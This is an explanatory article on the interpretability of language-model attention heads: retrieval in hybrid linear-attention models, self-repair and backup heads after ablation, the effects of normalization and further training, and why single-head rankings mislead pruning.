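Hybrid models combine layers of softmax attention, the standard mechanism, with layers of linear attention. Softmax layers can look up individual tokens, so researchers have mostly credited them with retrieving information from the context. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied what the linear layers contribute. They tested two families of hybrids, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, on prompts that each contained a dictionary of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and a question such as "What is the value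 of mango?" The pairs appeared in one of three formats: a plain dictionary, a bulleted list, or sentences that gave the value before the key.

Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, with one softmax attention layer after every three linear attention layers. To find where retrieval happens, Zeng and colleagues cut the model off after each layer in turn and converted the residual stream at that point to logits. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer, which raised it 67% of the way from chance to the full model's accuracy. They call this layer the reader. Their results are for the whole layer, so they don't show how much each head contributes.

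They then set the attention output of the three linear layers just before the reader to zero, leaving all the feed-forward parts and softmax layers in place. The reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy on the plain dictionary stayed at 1.00 because softmax layers further up recovered the answer, so checking that accuracy alone would have missed the change in the reader. But the model's preference for the right value over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits, and accuracy fell to 0.76 when values came before keys.

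Smaller models had no such backup. Without the corresponding block, accuracy fell to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0.00 in Granite4.0-1B, where the block is nine layers long.

Removing a block can disrupt a later layer in many ways, so these results alone don't establish what the block contributes. Zeng and colleagues therefore took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the final token from the first prompt into the second. Qwen3.5-9B then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format, and the reader's attention moved to the corresponding entry. Copying the output of any other single block had no effect.

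The block mainly affects the reader's query. Zeng and colleagues ran the model with and without the block, then combined the reader's queries from one run with its keys from the other. With the original queries and the keys from the run without the block, the reader still attended most to the correct entry on every prompt. With the original keys and the queries from the run without the block, it did so on only about half. They measured selectivity as the logarithm of the attention on the correct entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries. Selectivity fell from 5.45 to 4.80 when only the keys were replaced, and to 1.36 when only the queries were. This means the correct entry normally got about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one, but only about 4 times as much with the replaced queries.

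The block's recurrent state, its fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, seems to contain the information about which entry to look up. Copying only this state from one prompt to the other, just before the final token, redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the final token instead had no effect.

Zeng and colleagues call this the Address block, and the first block of linear layers the Encode block. Removing the Encode block reduced accuracy to 0.01, but copying its output at the final token from another prompt never changed the answer. In this task, the block preserves each token's identity, and a linear map applied to each token separately could replace it with no loss of accuracy. On ordinary text, the same replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block does much more there than preserve token identity. *Component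 Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) also finds that the first linear layer of a Qwen hybrid changes the residual stream far more than any other layer.

Larger models use several Address blocks, each of which guides different readers. In Qwen3.5-27B, copying any single block failed to redirect the answer, but copying five together redirected it in 98% of cases. Removing these blocks left accuracy at 1.00. Larger models are not always more robust, though. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, removing the Address blocks reduced accuracy to 0.34.

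### Restoring the input restores retrieval

If a reader fails only because it lacks a good query, supplying one from elsewhere should repair it. Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing the Address block of one model family with that of another. The two families, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, were trained independently and use different kinds of linear attention (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, respectively). Their residual streams also encode information differently, so Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps to translate between them, without updating either model's weights.

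The table gives the receiving model's accuracy on the plain dictionary. In one control, the researchers replaced the missing block with a linear map applied to each token. In another, they inserted the foreign block with its attention output set to zero, leaving only its feed-forward parts.

| Source of the block → receiving model | Block removed | Linear map only | Foreign block without attention | Foreign block |
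|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Granite4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Granite's softmax layers had the same matrices in every column. Retrieval failed when the query was missing and returned when a block from another model supplied it, so these layers could still do the lookup. The controls show that neither the fitted maps nor the feed-forward parts were the main cause of the recovery.

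The transfer from Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B was much weaker. Zeng and colleagues cut the Qwen model off after its first reader so that later layers couldn't compensate. The shortened but otherwise intact model scored 0.75. Granite4.0-7B normally uses two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them. The transplant may have recovered so little because it left that layer out.

These results measure answers, not attention. But in a related test on the two smaller models, copying only a block's output from one model to the other moved the reader's attention to the entry that the copied output specified. It is unknown whether the same repair would work on ordinary text, since every key and value in the task was a single token from a short list.

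A head that seems to have lost its function may only be missing the input it needs. Deleting it could then remove an ability that a repair elsewhere in the network could restore. This matters especially when engineers convert a trained transformer into a hybrid, because the remaining softmax heads may depend on the new linear layers for their queries.

### Later components

Later layers can't change what a head attends to or writes at the current token, because information only moves up through the layers. They can only change what becomes of its output. (Over a longer text, they can also change which token the model generates, and so the head's input at the next step.)

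Granite4.0-7B has two readers, at layers 25 and 35, and the first reader's effect on the answer depended on the second. When Zeng and colleagues copied the output of only the first Address block from another prompt, the reader at layer 25 gave 80% of its attention to the other prompt's entry. But the answer changed in just 3% of cases, because the reader at layer 35 still had the original query. When they also copied the output of the second block, layer 25 received the same altered input as before, but the answer changed every time.

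Later components can also cancel what a head has written. In a small four-layer model, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tracked how much of one first-layer head's output $b$ was still present in the residual stream $a$, using the ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer. In the third, six of the eight heads wrote vectors in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the earlier head's output. To check that these six heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input to their values. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. Pruning the six heads would therefore probably leave the earlier head's output in the stream for longer, although the earlier head would do the same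 thing as before.

Cancellation like this may be common in larger models, at least at the level of whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighboring layers in seven model families. In five, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the output of the one before it through most of the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighboring outputs, which is −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for unrelated ones, was about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often produced output partly in the missing direction instead, a form of self-repair.

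The reversal is also selective. The next layer almost completely cancels some of the main directions in which a layer writes and reinforces others by about half. The feed-forward parts seem to do most of the canceling, including canceling attention output from the same layer, while attention outputs from different layers tend to reinforce each other. Patrawala and colleagues did not examine single heads, but if their result holds for heads, deleting or retraining a feed-forward part could change how much of a nearby head's output remains. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model used for many of the best-known results on heads, so experiments on GPT-2 could underestimate this effect.

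### Normalization

Before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the unembedding, the model normalizes it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula for LayerNorm, a standard version of this step:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants learned in training. RMSNorm, a common alternative, leaves out the mean and in effect divides $x$ by its length. Since $x$ is a sum of component outputs, changing any one of them changes the divisor for all of them.

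Suppose a head writes a vector of length 3 and everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The sum has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the head's part a length of 0.6. If pruning halves the rest to length 2, the sum has length $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$, and the head's part has length 0.83 after division. The head's contribution has grown by 39%, even though the head has written the same vector.

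Normalization before the unembedding can rescale a head's output and so change its direct effect on the logits. Before a later layer, the same rescaling changes how strongly that layer responds to the head. Normalization can also rescale the head's own input, which can affect its attention. If a head takes both its queries and its keys from a part of the stream that has grown by 39%, its scores will be 1.92 times as large, because each score is the dot product of a query and a key. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become about 3.8, 0 and 0, and the largest attention weight rises from 0.79 to 0.96, which can change what the head writes.

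Edin and colleagues point out that ablating a component usually shrinks the divisor $\sigma$, which amplifies everything that remains and hides part of the ablation's effect. Researchers often avoid this by holding $\sigma$ fixed when they calculate a head's direct effect. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, averaged over all heads, these estimates differed from the true direct effects by 49% of the effects' average size. They then removed the normalization from the model by replacing each $\sigma$ with a constant, fine-tuning as they went. The model's prediction error rose only slightly, and the discrepancy disappeared. In a control model with ordinary normalization and the same amount of fine-tuning, the discrepancy was 58%.

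Some components seem to act mainly through the normalization divisor. Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium that push all logits up or down by about the same amount, which by itself has no effect on probabilities. Ablating them still changed the original model's prediction error, but had no effect in the version without normalization. Pruning such neurons would rescale every head's contribution to the output without changing what the heads write.

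### Further training

Training can change a head's four matrices directly, which can change any of the three kinds of function. It also changes the inputs to heads whose matrices stay fixed, so a frozen head may still behave differently.

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) provides a way to tell the two apart. In BLOOM-1b7, a model with 384 heads, more than a third of the heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text. Schallon reset the query, key and value matrices of 108 such heads to random numbers, set their output matrices to zero, and trained only these heads. All 108 began to attend to other tokens. Without the reset, 15 passes through the training data changed none of the collapsed heads' classifications, so a head can keep its behavior even when training can change its weights.

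Many frozen heads changed as well. Among about 200 heads outside the retrained group, 76 changed the share of attention they gave to the first token by more than five percentage points. So did 9 of the 18 frozen heads interspersed with the retrained ones. Two frozen heads in the last layer began to give most of their attention to the first token, and in one of them the share rose by 44 points. The frozen heads' matrices had not changed, so their inputs must have caused these shifts. The counts may understate how far the effects of training reached, because heads in the first six layers receive nothing from the retrained ones and could not have changed.

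Schallon regards much of this drift as useful reorganization, because the training text that caused more drift also led to better predictions. But the comparison covers only two training texts, and the retrained model did worse than the original on a separate set of test prompts. The attention measurements come from a single diagnostic prompt, so the counts might differ on other text.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested how much freezing weights protects a model's existing abilities. Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, at a learning rate high enough to cause forgetting, and measured its accuracy on three older tasks. On the worst of the three, accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.263 when all the weights could change, and to 0.356 when all attention weights were frozen. This does not show that the frozen heads behaved differently, since the retrained feed-forward parts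 alone could have caused the loss.

A more direct test comes from an image classifier, in which Aguilar could cut the connections from trainable neurons to frozen ones. With 70% of the neurons frozen and these connections cut, the network kept 57% accuracy on the old task when the frozen neurons were carefully chosen, and much less when they were chosen at random. With the connections left in place, the careful choice was no better than a random one. A transformer's residual stream keeps such connections in place, so Aguilar concludes that freezing a component's weights is not enough to preserve what it computes.

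Training also affects how work is split between attention and the other components. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports that in small transformers trained from scratch, the design of the feed-forward part affects how much of the correct logit comes from attention. A head's share of a task can therefore depend on which other components the model had during training.

After further training, a change in a head's attention could come from its matrices, its input or both. We can separate these by running the original matrices on the new model's residual stream, and the new matrices on the original model's, to see which combination reproduces the change. If the original matrices produce the new attention pattern when given the new input, the change came from the input rather than from retraining the head.

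## What do the other heads do when one is removed?

The simplest way to change a transformer is to remove a head without any further training. In many models, later components make up for part of the removed head's effect, but researchers disagree about whether this self-repair involves heads taking on new functions.

### Backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit

The first example came from GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, where three Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, and to their surprise the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads had become the main contributors to the right answer. Wang and colleagues named eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads.

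Before the ablation, four of the eight heads already attended to the right name and copied it, but with less effect than the Name Mover Heads. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two favored "John". The ablation also changed the two heads that normally lower the right name's logit. One lowered it less, and the other, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), began to raise it.

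Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed their behavior. They are in the same layer as two of the Name Mover Heads and one layer before the third, so they received the same input and wrote the same output as before the ablation. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the growth in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They ablated each head in the intact model and again with the three Name Mover Heads already removed, then ranked heads by how much their effect increased. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. Removing the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the combined direct effect of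 the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so part of the repair depends on these heads. This further loss is only about half of the rise in their direct effect, probably because other components responded to the freezing.

The repair also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal caused about the same damage and change in output as removing the Name Mover Heads. When they removed these sets instead, the backups outranked other heads only about 40% of the time, no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports that compensation for removing a whole block of a vision model similarly depends on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

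### The Hydra effect

Self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for a removed part, can occur without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout taught networks to do this, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

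In examples from McGrath and colleagues, ablating one attention layer substantially increased the direct effect of a single later attention layer, while the others hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Later feed-forward layers, which often lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

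For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would appear to have an effect of only about 0.3 when ablated. Attention layers contributed much of the repair when the ablated layer was early, but almost all of it came from feed-forward layers when layer 23 of 32 was ablated.

### Single heads on ordinary text

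These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on general text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its own training data, replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair as

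$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in that logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the result would be −0.2, which means that later components had got worse and added to the damage.

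Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads, mainly in later layers, across several models including GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B. Because a head usually matters for only a few tokens, they also examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a useful head still did some harm on average.

The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens, from almost none to enough to raise the logit above its value before the ablation. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit. An ablation score therefore can't be converted into a direct effect with a fixed correction, such as assuming that 70% of every late head's effect is repaired.

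*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) uses a different score to track the Hydra effect as small models train. The score is the largest increase in any later layer's contribution to the correct logit after a head is ablated. It measures the strongest response but not the overall repair, since other layers may contribute less than before.

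### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair needs no response from other heads or neurons. In the Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer work in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the heads in the last layer. Even so, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for these heads. If $S$ is the normalization divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the logit changes by

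$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Ablation usually shrinks the divisor, so the first term offsets part of the loss. If the correct token's logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets almost half of the loss. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

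Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalization makes up for about 30% of its direct effect in many layers. They consider this a rough guide because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average. Two later studies suggest a smaller role. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization divisors fixed, the backup heads' effect still grew about 80% as much. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization.

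Part of this disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Rescaling amplifies the logits of wrong answers as well as the right one. If "Mary" has a logit of 12 and "John" a logit of 9, multiplying both by 1.02 raises "Mary" by 0.24 but widens the gap between them by only 0.06. Normalization therefore looks much more important if you measure a single logit, as Rushing and Nanda did, than if you measure the difference between two.

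Neurons in later feed-forward layers also do some of the repair. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair. In the last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the one that responded most offset 10% of a certain head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons did this in different cases. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, and their changes partly canceled out.

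Attention heads can work in the same way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two that oppose the right name. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression, it kept 77% of its effect on general web text.

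In the Mary-and-John sentence, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction. Removing the Name Mover Heads leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, so it suppresses less. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, account for 39% of the self-repair in this circuit. If head 10.7 is removed, head 11.10 can suppress the prediction instead, because the prediction is still there in layer 11.

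Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these sources together. If $D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads and $H$ the actual fall in the logit difference, then

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the reduction in suppression, $B$ the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalization for most of the remaining 0.14.

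### New behavior, or old behavior in a new situation?

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that two different mechanisms can make an ablation look harmless. One component writes $x$, a later one writes $f$, and the output is $x + f$. In the first mechanism, $f$ is always $-x$, so the later component cancels whatever the first one writes. In the second, $f$ is zero while the first component works normally and equals the missing value when it doesn't. The ablation score is zero in both cases, but the later component takes over the first one's job only in the second.

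Head 10.7 resembles the first case. After the ablation, it attends less to "Mary", writes a different vector and has a different effect on the answer, so its function on this prompt has changed in all three senses. But it still suppresses whatever earlier components predict, so that description of the head remains accurate even though "opposes the right name" no longer is.

McDougall and colleagues found that when the Name Mover Heads copy a name, the suppression heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the Name Mover Heads therefore makes the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it. The backups don't seem to be responding to the prediction itself. When McDougall and colleagues edited the backups' queries to reflect the ablation except in the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", most backups responded about as much as before. Something else in the Name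 Mover Heads' output must normally reduce the backups' attention to the name, and nobody has identified it.

The backup heads can already copy names before any head is removed. Rushing and Nanda report that they sometimes do so in the intact model on more general text. They also copied names when given the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read. One explanation is that several heads can copy the name, and the first to do so leaves a signal that it has been copied. Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a guess at the next token held in the residual stream. They consider this connection speculative, and note that the model doesn't appear to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads. On this evidence, "backup" describes what these heads do on Mary-and-John prompts rather than a separate type of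 head.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair only reveals what components were already doing. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied this signal from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its full reverse ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the original answer:

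$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, $\text{own}_r$ averages about −0.22 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.73. Its contribution is therefore −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 when the signal is removed and 0.51 when it is reversed. The 0.73 logits of apparent repair after removal come from the neuron opposing the answer less strongly than it does in the intact model. A component that acted only as a backup would instead contribute a constant amount until most of the signal was gone.

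Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the signal, and the 16 that reinforced it would make an ablation more damaging. Ahmad and colleagues also varied the signal from two Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit fitted the formula, and all seven opposed the signal. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response, but all the later heads responded when the researchers measured against a different reference.

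These results are good evidence against a sudden switch. They are weaker evidence that nothing new happens, because a head's attention could move gradually from "John" to "Mary" as the signal fades, which would also change its contribution smoothly. The exact shape of the change is also uncertain. Curves predicted the results at intermediate strengths better than straight lines did, but hardly changed the estimated slopes.

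Whether a backup head has changed its function depends on how broadly we define the function. Its matrices are the same, and it already copied names in other contexts. But on the Mary-and-John prompts it may attend to a different name, and it has a larger effect on the answer. A ranking of heads on those prompts depends only on the size of that effect. A head can even rise in the ranking without behaving differently, if the ablation removes components that would otherwise have compensated for its removal.

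### Repair in larger models

Self-repair seems to protect larger models less, at least on one task. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, on Mary-and-John prompts. In each model, they ablated enough retrieval heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the test with the main backup heads frozen at their original outputs, and again with the suppression heads frozen as well. Negative numbers in the table mean the model preferred the right name more strongly after the ablation.

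| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss, while in the three larger ones between 54% and 68% of it reached the output. One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. The suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. The backup heads in the 12B model still respond, since freezing them increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. But the net change across all the heads that could provide backup was only 0.07 logits.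 Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' responses may cancel others', but they have not tested this.

Size probably isn't the whole explanation. The 6.9B model repaired about a third of the loss, whereas McGrath and colleagues' model of about the same size repaired about 70%, in tests that used factual prompts and removed whole layers. Gupta and colleagues also had only one trained model of each size, although they found the same trend in a second family, OPT.

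The same pattern appeared when they kept the main retrieval heads but rounded their weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models smaller. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between. An engineer who tests this rounding on a small model could therefore underestimate the harm to a larger one.

### Unimportant, or covered?

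If ablating a head has little effect, the head may be unimportant, or other components may be compensating for its loss. Comparing the head's direct and total effects can help distinguish these cases. A Name Mover Head has a large direct effect, so a small total effect suggests compensation. But this comparison misses compensation for heads that work through other components, because those heads have little direct effect. Attention patterns can reveal some of these cases, as in Qwen3.5-9B, where later layers recovered the answer after an earlier reader no longer located the correct entry.

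Rushing and Nanda point out that a head's "true effect" is unclear when the rest of the network fully compensates for its removal. The total effect is the right measure for an engineer who plans to delete only that head, because it includes the compensation. It is a poor guide for deleting several heads, since a later deletion may remove whatever compensated for an earlier one.

Backup heads are even harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. No score based only on those measurements can separate them, so a static ranking could put both at the bottom. They differ only after the head that the backup covers for is removed.

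Gong and colleagues' method requires the researcher to specify which heads to remove, and it is less reliable outside the circuit where it worked well. They tested it on four kinds of heads, freezing each candidate after the ablation to measure how much it repaired. The method's ranking of the candidates agreed with the measured repair better than chance in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

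Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to identify most of the important heads despite self-repair, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads near the cutoff for importance are the most likely to be misclassified, especially if some are repaired much more than others.

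## Why can a ranking of single heads fail once several are changed?

A static ranking usually comes from removing each head alone, but engineers who prune a model may remove hundreds together. The ranking is a reliable guide only if the losses from removing single heads roughly add up. Self-repair can prevent this, but losses can also fail to add up when nothing in the network compensates.

### Losses that don't add up

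Let $v(S)$ be the model's performance when only the heads in the set $S$ are intact, and let $N$ be the set of all heads. The loss from removing a set of heads $R$ is

$$L(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R)$$

A static ranking uses only the single losses $L(A)$, $L(B)$ and so on. The interaction of two heads is the part of their joint loss that the single losses leave out:

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

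Suppose a model scores 100 with all its heads. Removing head A or head B alone lowers the score by 1, and removing head C alone lowers it by 10. Removing A and B together lowers it by 60, because either can do the same necessary job without the other, so their interaction is 60 − 1 − 1 = 58. C does not interact with A. An engineer who uses the static ranking to choose two heads to remove will pick A and B, expecting a score of 98 but getting 40. Removing A and C would have left 89. Scoring the heads again after removing A would have revealed the problem, since removing B would then lower the score by 60 − 1 = 59, while removing C would still lower it by 10.

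Two heads may also be useful only together, for instance if D finds a position and E copies the token there. Removing either causes a loss of 30, and so does removing both, so the interaction is −30. Suppose the model also has heads F and G, which each cause a loss of 20 when removed and interact with nothing. An engineer who follows the static ranking would remove F and G, for a loss of 40, although removing D and E would cause a loss of only 30. Re-scoring after removing F doesn't change this choice, because removing G would still add a loss of 20, while removing D or E would add 30. Re-scoring would help only if D had already been removed, since E's loss would then be zero but the static ranking would still place E above F and G.

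*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and uses "ADDER gate" for components whose effects simply add. The paper studies connections between components rather than whole heads. As with patching single heads, removing connections one at a time misses OR gates, and restoring them one at a time misses AND gates, so using both tests can show which arrangement is present.

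Interactions can involve more than two heads. If any one of three heads can do a job alone, removing one or two of them costs nothing. Every pair then has an interaction of zero, and the loss appears only when the third head goes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general formula for activation patching:

$$L(R) = \sum_{h \in R} L(h) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq R \\ |T| \ge 2}} I(T)$$

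Here $I(T)$ is the joint loss of the set $T$ minus the single losses and interactions of all its smaller subsets.

### When a static ranking is safe

If the interactions are zero, removing the $k$ heads with the lowest scores does the least possible damage. The ranking also works if interactions are small compared with the gaps between scores. Let $g$ be the gap between the highest score among the removed heads and the lowest score among the remaining ones. Swapping a removed head for a remaining one raises the sum of the single losses by at least $g$. So if the total interaction within every set of $k$ heads is smaller in size than $g/2$, removing a different set of $k$ heads would not do less damage. In the first example, $g$ is 9, but the interaction of A and B is 58, which is much larger than $g/2$.

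This condition is stricter than necessary. If interactions added the same amount to the loss for every set, the ranking would still identify the right heads, although the predicted damage would be wrong. But the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of heads grows. A set of 336 heads contains 56,280 pairs, so an average interaction of only 0.001 points per pair would add about 56 points to the loss. Neighboring scores in a list of several hundred heads may also be almost equal. A static ranking is therefore safer for identifying a few heads that stand out than for choosing a cutoff in the middle of a long list.

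### Scoring again after each removal

Greedy re-scoring removes the head with the lowest loss, scores all the remaining heads again, and repeats. Gong and colleagues prove that the new score of a head $b$, after the heads in $R$ are gone, is

$$L(R \cup \{b\}) - L(R) = L(b) + \sum_{\emptyset \ne U \subseteq R} I(U \cup \{b\})$$

A single measurement thus includes every interaction between $b$ and the missing heads, even those that involve three or more heads. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, removing one of the eight backup heads from the intact model causes an average loss of 0.046 logits. The loss rises to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after one, two and three Name Mover Heads have been removed. The average loss for randomly chosen heads does not rise.

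The main drawback is cost. A model with 28 layers of 16 heads has 448 heads, so a static ranking requires 448 evaluations, each of which runs the model on a full set of test prompts. Removing 336 of the heads one at a time, with re-scoring, requires

$$448 + 447 + \dots + 113 = 94{,}248$$

evaluations, about 210 times as many. Removing 16 heads between scorings reduces this to 6,048, but both members of a redundant pair may then go in the same batch. Measuring the interaction of every pair in advance would take another 100,128 evaluations and would still miss larger groups.

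Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, although they looked for the most important heads rather than the least important. For each of four tasks, they selected five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and set those heads' outputs to zero. The table shows the drop in performance in percentage points.

| Task | Static ranking (1,024 evaluations) | Greedy re-scoring (5,120) | Regression on random subsets (100 or 200) |
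|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

The heads from the static ranking did 68% to 86% as much damage as those from re-scoring. For the last column, Bair and colleagues removed random sets of heads and fitted a regression that gives each head one coefficient and treats interactions as noise. The regression nearly matched re-scoring on swearing, perhaps because each coefficient reflects runs in which many other heads were also removed. But its results vary from run to run, and over three random seeds they averaged only 40.6 points for math and 18.3 for rhyming.

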